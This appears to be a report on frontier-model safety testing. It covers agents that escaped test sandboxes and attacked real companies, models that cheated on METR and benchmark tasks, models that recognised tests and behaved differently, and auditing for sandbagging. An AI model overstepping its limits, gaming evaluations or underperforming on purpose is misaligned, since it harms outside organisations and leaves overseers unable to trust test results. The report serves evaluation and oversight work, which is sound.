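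Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into the real website's database. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public index. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware. In the remaining run, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application.

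In all four Opus runs, the model came across evidence that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then dismissed the idea, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. Testers evidently cannot rely on a model to recognise a real target and stop.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas UK AISI's rate was about one in 12. UK AISI counted every action outside the scope of its test, while Anthropic looked for cases in which models had reached real systems. UK AISI had also given agents a hard task and an open connection. Neither rate is a safe estimate for another organisation's test.

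Irregular says the public disclosures involve one underlying issue in a single scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like one incident. Irregular's description may be accurate, since a single fault can lead to several break-ins. But its report gave no total number of attacks on real systems, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage the fault did across all the firm's customers.

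### A break-out

OpenAI's agents started in an environment closed to the internet, but they could obtain software through a proxy, an intermediary server. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for information that would help them solve the test or get around it, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*.

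Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, which also affected four accounts at other services. METR investigated the incident and found that isolation between agents had also failed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This is the hardest of these failures to prevent. OpenAI had closed the environment, but the agents found a new way out, so checking the settings would not have been enough.

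### How the incidents came to light

| Test | What revealed the problem | When |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | Security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
| Anthropic's models in an outside environment | Anthropic searched its past runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident | In a later review |
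| OpenAI's internal test | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI then linked it to its own agents | Disclosed on 16 July and linked on 20 July, after an attack on 11–13 July |

UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring. The institute had no monitor on the test itself that could have blocked the first action.

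Victims may not raise the alarm either. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything until it told them.

Irregular gives a good explanation of why it did not find the problem in its logs sooner. The records of a cyber test are full of attacks, because attacking is the task, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. Attacks on real systems were also rare and usually came after hundreds of steps. Reading a sample of the records would not have helped much, because a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

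Checking where an agent's traffic goes is easier than checking whether its behaviour looks suspicious. The same attack may be legitimate or criminal depending on the address it targets, and software can compare each address with a list of permitted ones.

### What testers and developers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the NCSC, the institute tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. They also check that a task can be solved by the intended route.

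UK AISI's priorities were different a year earlier. In August 2025, it said its main concern was that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, though it already advised more secure sandboxes for more capable models. It has since admitted that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Before resuming them in August, it built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic also requires outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models on isolated systems with no internet access by default,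 check the security before starting and watch the models throughout, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*.

Irregular expanded its manual review of what models do and created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's set-up with the customer and to keep checking for real domains that match its fictional names. These checks will take time, so developers who want safer tests may have to wait longer for results. Irregular says it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run an evaluation involving thousands of simulations.

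OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions. By November, it had decided to train its own most capable models without live internet access. It runs them in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers kept separate from the physical machine), on a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of this setup.

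Governments have also published voluntary guidance. In October, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for incidents during training and testing. On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have reduced the safeguards. A developer could make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

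### Steps for a test manager

Planning should start with a threat model, a written account of how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network route. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the American agencies advise people designing controls to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. The threat model should also cover what an agent could learn about its testers. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who a human operator was, despite countermeasures.

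A person should then solve the task by the intended route, using exactly the instructions the agent will receive. This would probably have exposed the faulty prompts in UK AISI's test. Designers should also search for the target names before every run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last check. Names ending in ".test" avoid this problem because internet standards reserve that ending and nobody can register it, but they make it obvious to the agent that the target is artificial.

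The network should start closed, with a short list of permitted destinations that the agent can reach only through a monitored gateway. To give the manager evidence that it is closed, a person can log in to the machine the agent will use and try to get out by every available route, including software downloads and the system that looks up domain names. The American practices recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before a test, but using AI for this only where an escape could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

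A simple connection check would have caught Irregular's mistake, but it would probably have missed the flaw at OpenAI, where the agents got out through a service OpenAI had provided for them. Agents could get out through any permitted route, so each one needs a second barrier behind it.

Clear instructions help, as UK AISI found when it varied what it told GPT-6 Astra about internet access. However, the Australian government cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The instructions also have to be accurate. A manager who tells an agent that it has no internet access should first have confirmed this on the same day.

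Any passwords or access tokens that the agent receives should work only for that test and expire soon afterwards, and staff should be able to revoke them at once. Expiry dates do not affect accounts that an agent opens for itself on outside services, as happened at UK AISI, so preventing that depends on the network controls. Using a fresh machine for each run and searching for anything the last agent left behind make it harder for one agent's misconduct to help the next agent.

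During the test, software should check each action before it takes effect and block any that would leave the permitted area. The American practices also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password or server. No agent has a proper reason to touch one, so any contact shows an agent has gone too far. If the monitoring fails, the test should stop until the monitoring works again. The NCSC's interim advice, summarised in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is to make it easy for outsiders to see whom an agent's traffic comes from. A company that notices something strange can then contact the tester directly. This is another reason to block anonymity networks such as Tor.

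Staff need to rehearse stopping the test. They should know who can give the order and be able to disconnect the machines without first calling a meeting. Agents can do a lot in even an hour. If the 17,600 actions recovered by Hugging Face were spread over three full days, the agents averaged about 240 an hour. The first stop should therefore be automatic, with a person deciding afterwards whether to resume. It should preserve the test environment and the agents' records unchanged for investigators.

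Records matter most when a fault is discovered months later. SC Media's commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the version of the test environment, its network rules, the permitted targets and the safeguards that were on. The record should also include whether other customers shared the environment and where the tester stored the evidence. A tester that discovers a fault during one customer's work can then search its records for every other run that used the same configuration. The commentary suggests that the contract give the customer a right to be told about any serious fault in an environment its tests used, no matter whose test revealed it, and to ask which of its past runs were affected.

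The manager should know in advance whom to notify. UK AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had dealt with. OpenAI heard about Sol's part in the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. That delay may be reasonable when staff have many transcripts to read, but a contract could require an early warning, with details to follow. The American agencies also ask for voluntary reports of near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents, and these are useful because an agent's failed attempt to get into a system shows where another agent may try.

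### What a sealed test can miss

Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and search for known flaws in their targets. A model tested without internet access may fail a task that it could complete for a criminal, and the developer may underestimate the danger. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test.

The effect of internet access on test results is unclear. OpenAI and Irregular got different results with GPT-6 Astra, but web access was only one of several differences between their tests. A better experiment would give the same model the same tasks with and without a local copy of the relevant documentation and tools. A large difference would suggest that sealed tests without such copies understate the model's ability.

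Diario TI describes a proposal to increase an agent's access in stages. Testers would begin with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for sensitive actions. This seems a sensible default because many tasks never need the later stages, and testers who do need them will already know how the agent behaves in the earlier ones.

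Local copies can replace much of what an agent would read online. Even "read-only" web access lets an agent send information out, because it can put the information in the address of a page it requests. People are harder to replace. UK AISI has used other AI models to play software maintainers, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. To test whether an agent can deceive a person, testers could recruit volunteers, who would have agreed to take part, unlike the maintainer on GitHub.

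## Reading the results and deciding on release

Testing gives the developer a set of scores, and many of the scores for agents come from ten runs or fewer. Before anyone decides whether to release the model, someone has to work out how much can be concluded from the scores.

### What ten runs can settle

Suppose a model attempts a simulated attack ten times and fails every time. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. To find the highest plausible success rate, testers calculate the rate at which a model would fail every attempt only 5% of the time. This rate, known as a one-sided 95% bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n independent failures, or about 26% after ten.

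| Attempts, all of them failures | Success rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 25.9% |
| 20 | Up to 13.9% |
| 50 | Up to 5.8% |
| 100 | Up to 3.0% |
| 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |

Beyond about 30 attempts, the bound is close to three divided by the number of attempts, so halving it takes twice as many runs. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on UK AISI's hardest range was $429 per run, so at that rate ten agent runs cost about $4,300 and 300 cost about $129,000. After 100 straight failures, the true success rate could still be 3%, which would give an attacker who could try 20 times about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

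A few successes don't make the estimated success rate much more precise. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the attack might work rarely or most of the time. The three successes do prove that the model can carry out the attack, a possibility that ten failures would not have ruled out.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). UK AISI elsewhere reports three completions for GPT-5.5, which raises the figure to about 18%. Sol is probably the better model, since it also did better on the institute's expert puzzles, but the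 range result alone is modest evidence.

OpenAI reports the puzzle scores as 95.0% ± 9.8% for Sol and 85.0% ± 11.6% for GPT-5.5, without explaining what the ± covers. Taken literally, Sol's range extends to 104.8%. Simple error formulas can produce impossible ranges like this when a score is close to 100%.

Question sets have more items than agent tests have runs, but scores on the shorter ones are still imprecise. GPT-5.6 passed OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge with 84.1%, against a threshold of 80%. The margin of error is about nine points either way, so a slightly different set of questions could have turned the pass into a fail. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. A model that misunderstands one procedure may get all three wrong, so the set gives less information than 156 unrelated questions would.

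These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent. Ten failures caused by the same missing file amount to one failure, and running the test another 90 times with the file still missing would only make the mistaken result look more convincing.

### How scoring and the harness move a result

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring decision. METR measured the model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. It treats a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests METR would grade it on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

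| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The estimates are this unstable because they depend on the longest tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Relabelling a few attempts can therefore change the estimate substantially.

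None of the three ways of handling cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it did not do, although finding a hole in a test environment is itself a kind of hacking and therefore relevant to cyber ability. METR considered none of the resulting numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

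The same issue had arisen with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, the model's time horizon was initially estimated at roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting the tests. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours.

Results also depend on the harness and the token budget. When UK AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long record so that the model does not lose track of its work. A tester who leaves out such a feature may underestimate what the model can do.

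The right test set-up depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI's playbook recommends using the strongest credible harness to estimate what a model can do, and the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model in a comparison. A safeguard test should use a harness that the attacker in question could plausibly build. The playbook also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $100 and works 5% of the time, a success costs about $2,000 on average, which some criminals would be willing to pay.

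Scores on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. In July, Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. In September, when the firm compared Sol with Astra, Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Additional challenges, a better harness or more attempts could each explain the change. Comparing Sol's July score with Astra's 38% would exaggerate the improvement between the two models.

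The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison between models. OpenAI built its latest internal capture-the-flag test from 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 96.7% is impressive in itself, but GPT-5.3-Codex is bound to score poorly on puzzles chosen partly because it usually failed them.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A developer can rule out a danger by testing the model on easier tasks that anyone attempting the harmful one would have to manage. If the model fails them, it can't do the harmful task either. Ruling a danger in requires showing that the model can do the harmful task itself or something very close to it.

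| | The model fails | The model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary task that is easier than the harmful one | Danger ruled out, if the testers got the best from the model | Nothing settled |
| The harmful task, or a close equivalent | Not shown to be dangerous, but not ruled out for easier kinds of harm | Danger ruled in |

Evaluators can easily rule out danger when a model does badly on expert question sets, but they lose that argument once it outscores the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on practical virology questions than every expert who had taken the test, so nobody can now argue that it knows too little to help someone make a virus. But the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because making a virus takes more than answering questions. OpenAI's High rating in biology is therefore a precaution.

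A developer can use harder tests to try to show that a model still lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's three design tests for Critical biological capability serve this purpose, and GPT-5.6 failed all of them. OpenAI reasons that errors multiply over a long project, so one unreliable step can hold back the whole project. If a project has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, all five succeed in 0.24% of attempts, while at 80% per step they succeed in 33%. However, a well-equipped laboratory could compensate for a low success rate by testing many designs at once and keeping the one that works. There may also be ways to create a dangerous pathogen that need none of the three skills tested.

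OpenAI ruled out Critical cyber capability for GPT-5.6 Sol using VulnLMP, a test in which the model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol found real flaws and in some cases gained a degree of control over the target, but it never produced a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI reached the same conclusion for the smaller Terra and Luna because they did worse than Sol on other tests.

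This argument is in tension with OpenAI's description of its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. To rule out a dangerous capability, the developer must also argue that better tools, more computing power or a skilled user would not give the model that capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) limited its finding to "the conditions tested" and gave the remaining uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases. The finding also applied only to that model, and by September another model, Astra, had broken out of a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's own tests.

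### Checking that a score is valid

Even a precise score can overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised the answers. The best protection is to keep some questions private. OpenAI did this with GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in computational biology, according to mattsbiodefense (2026) in the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things*. The company published ten problems, gave 50 to the testing firm Artificial Analysis to score independently and kept the rest. A model that does much better on the published problems than on private ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the published ones, although ten problems are too few to reveal a small difference.

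SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unique pieces of text, in its test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Testers can check whether a finished model can complete the string, which would mean the test has probably leaked. The questions may have leaked even if the model can't complete it, because someone could have copied them without the string.

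To catch other problems, a reviewer reads the transcripts, sorts the runs into honest successes, shortcuts, refusals, equipment faults and real failures, and looks for signs of deliberate underperformance. UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples in its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect the cheating rate, so the rate partly reflects the test.

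A flawed test can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI dropped one of its older tests of AI research skills after finding that it included tasks that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

Automated graders need checking too. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union), advises testers to compare an automated grader's judgements with human ones on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of the ability they care about.

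### What a report must disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed checklist for reporting biology and chemistry tests. It covers the threat, how the test works, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation. Under STREAM, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

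The network's guidance, finished in July 2026, covers automatically graded tests. It leaves out agents, safeguards, human trials and the interpretation of results, the areas where release decisions are hardest. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI fills some of these gaps by asking testers to disclose the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks.

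Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the public report. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has also argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive test questions and jailbreaks.

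#### Grading the GPT-5.6 system card

The biology part of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card does well by these standards on thresholds and poorly on uncertainty.

| What the standards ask for | What OpenAI provides | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The threat, and the result that would change the rating | A suspected bottleneck for each level and a threshold for all seven tests, but no sample question with a model's answer | Good |
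| How the test works | The number, format and origin of the questions, but not who or what graded the short answers | Fair |
| The exact system tested | Results at several levels of reasoning effort, but not which checkpoint took the four tests for High or whether it was helpful-only | Weak |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Run counts for several cyber tests, but none in the text for the four tests for High | Weak |
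| Comparison with people | The number of experts and the percentile used on three of the four tests for High, but little on how the experts worked | Fair |
| Interpretation | A clear link from scores to rating and an admission that laboratory studies could change it, but no checkable forecast | Fair |

The gaps matter more for the finding that the model is not Critical than for the High rating, which OpenAI gave as a precaution. The model may have missed the Critical thresholds only because the testers failed to draw out its full abilities, and readers have little information to judge whether that happened.

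OpenAI's summaries of outside work are fair but incomplete. The card reports that METR did not trust its own measurement and links to METR's full report, but leaves out the three estimates. OpenAI also suggests that the cheating may reflect training meant to make the model more persistent. The fuller internal report on the safeguards remains private, and the card includes no statement from any outsider who has read it.

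STREAM also calls for developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release. OpenAI doesn't state this for GPT-5.6. For GPT-6.2 Astra, only one working day separated SecureBio's final report from the release. OpenAI had already seen preliminary findings, but it had little time to consider anything new in the final report.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI makes its release decisions on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, and outside testers have no vote. Testers have the most influence when they find something specific that staff can fix. OpenAI says it dealt with every finding from the four private teams that attacked GPT-5.6 before launch. UK AISI gave a broader warning that more testing would turn up similar jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by promising further work, but still released the model.

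France's national institute advises testers with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. This is good advice for any outside tester. If a developer can't name a result that would delay the launch, it probably wants the test for information or publicity, and the tester should know that before agreeing to it.

### Four release decisions

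| Model | What happened | What prompted it | Part played by outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, then general release | A request from the US government | The American centre ran more tests before the general release; results unpublished |
| Claude Fable 5 | Suspended for all users, then restored with a new filter | A US export-control directive | A report by Amazon researchers set it off |
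| GPT-6 Astra | Released with its strongest cyber functions restricted | OpenAI's own Critical rating | Supporting evidence, some of it mixed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release shelved | OpenAI's internal tests | None known |

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it keeps new tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems.

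CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

Both descriptions are partly right, because the government had no licensing power but had just used export controls against Anthropic. The centre has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests resolved a real doubt.

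#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with strong cyber safeguards. It gave selected partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. A ban on foreign users followed three days later, and it also covered those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

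According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

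Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is correct, the bypass the Amazon researchers found was real but not dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can easily repeat the test.

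The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The government then lifted the controls. If the centre did think highly of the original safeguards, asking it to examine the Amazon report first might have avoided an 18-day shutdown.

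There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

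#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI itself restricted access to Astra, whose Critical cyber rating it confirmed on 1 September. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while the public got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

Outside tests were not the main reason for Astra's Critical rating. Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for it than OpenAI's own results did. Before launch, UK AISI reported that Astra sometimes acted outside its permitted limits. OpenAI included this in the system card but released the model anyway. UK AISI's strongest evidence for the rating, from its "Zero Energy" network, became public only after launch. The results of the US government's review of Astra are secret.

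#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest example among these four of a test stopping a release, and the developer's own staff did the testing.

UK AISI had found similar behaviour in the previous model, and it published its results on unrequested supply-chain attacks on the day the news broke. Its work may have made OpenAI's staff look harder for the problem, but no public evidence shows that it did. If an outside tester had examined GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's confidentiality terms for unreleased models might prevent it from saying so.

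## What passing the tests cannot guarantee

A clean test result shows only that these testers, with this access and in this much time, did not find the danger in this version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a suitably limited conclusion. After testing a system for three weeks through its API (the connection that programs use to send it requests), an auditor reports finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Shortening this to "the system is safe" would leave out the length of the test, the type of access and the word "reliably", and would extend the conclusion to dangers other than novel cyberattacks.

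A clean result is more reassuring if the test was likely to detect the danger. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability 70% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 7%. If the detection rate is only 30%, the chance falls to about 15%. Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for a biological or cyber test, so readers have to estimate it from the testers' access and methods.

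### Ability the testers did not draw out

A model may fail a test on a task it could do because the prompts were poor, a tool was missing or the computing budget ran out. On UK AISI's cyber ranges, for example, scores are still rising with the token budget. In such cases, OpenAI recommends describing the score as the model's performance with that harness and budget, and as a lower bound on its ability.

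The results of safeguard tests also depend on the tester's tools. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried their jailbreak from one step of a long task to the next. A tester who only typed prompts into a chat window might have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger.

In biology, a skilled user may supply what a model lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an expert's guidance, so testing the model alone will not show what the two could do together.

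Better elicitation takes time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that short test windows reduce rigour. OpenAI now asks outside testers of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex and advises them on getting the best performance. That helps, but testers who rely on the developer's advice may also miss what the developer missed. Fine-tuning access gives them a method that doesn't depend on that advice. They can also plot the score against the budget to show readers whether the score had levelled off.

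### Models that recognise a test

Many tests look artificial. For example, real customers rarely describe a problem in exactly the detail needed to grade the answer, or ask a model to find a hidden flag. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In the paper's worked example, a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, below the developer's limit of 10%. If test conditions reduce misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 and the rate in ordinary use is 25%. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because every repetition would estimate the same 5%.

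A model that carries out an attack in a test is capable of that attack, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may misbehave more often after release, so test results are weaker evidence that a bad behaviour is rare.

#### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored each model by the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

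A rough calculation shows why the improvement matters. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. If its ratings follow bell curves and it makes both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.89 means it classifies about 81% of cases correctly. It would then misbehave in 19% of tests and 81% of real cases, so the real rate would be about four times the rate seen in tests. At a score of 0.76, the real rate would be about twice the test rate. A model that classified 99% of cases correctly would misbehave in only one test in 100, and a short series of tests would probably miss it.

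This result is close to a worst case because Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. Without that prompt, a model may never assess whether it is being tested, or the assessment may not affect what it does. The scores also depend on the material. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed.

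Models do not always mention it when they recognize a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. In separate work, Anthropic translated a model's internal activations into text and found signs that it recognized a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Because these figures come from different tests, the gap between 9% and 26% only suggests that some recognition goes unmentioned.

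Anthropic also acknowledged in its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's page of findings on each model, Apollo declined to formally assess Opus 4.6. Ivanov writes on the forum LessWrong that Apollo gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness that Apollo had seen by May 2026.

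#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognize a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI cautioned that better recognition of tests might have affected the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to a further experiment in the same work, in which covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested.

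Apollo Research found evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately underperformed, but GPT-5.5 did not appear to. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge, and it still answered practically every question correctly. However, it showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test (a test of whether a model does what its developers intend) in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. It might have answered correctly because of that suspicion, so its high score is weaker evidence that it would not deliberately underperform.

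#### What this means for biology and cyber results

Most of these measurements come from alignment tests, and there is much less evidence about tests of dangerous abilities. Li and colleagues did include Cybench, a set of cyber security tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 identified transcripts of those tasks as tests between 60% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the question.

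An experiment quoted in a LessWrong discussion that Ivanov started provides more direct evidence. Researchers planted false labels in GPT-5's tasks, and the model refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber abilities. It rarely mentioned the label in its answer. A cyber test containing such a clue could therefore make a model look less able and safer than it is. No comparable measurement seems to exist for biology.

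Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

In biology, deliberate underperformance would matter mainly for OpenAI's conclusion that a model is not Critical, because that conclusion relies on the model failing. In safeguard tests, the main concern is the model's own refusals, which could differ if the model detects that it is being tested. Filters that run as separate programs apply the same rules either way, which is another reason to report refusals and filters separately.

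### Catching deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

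The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

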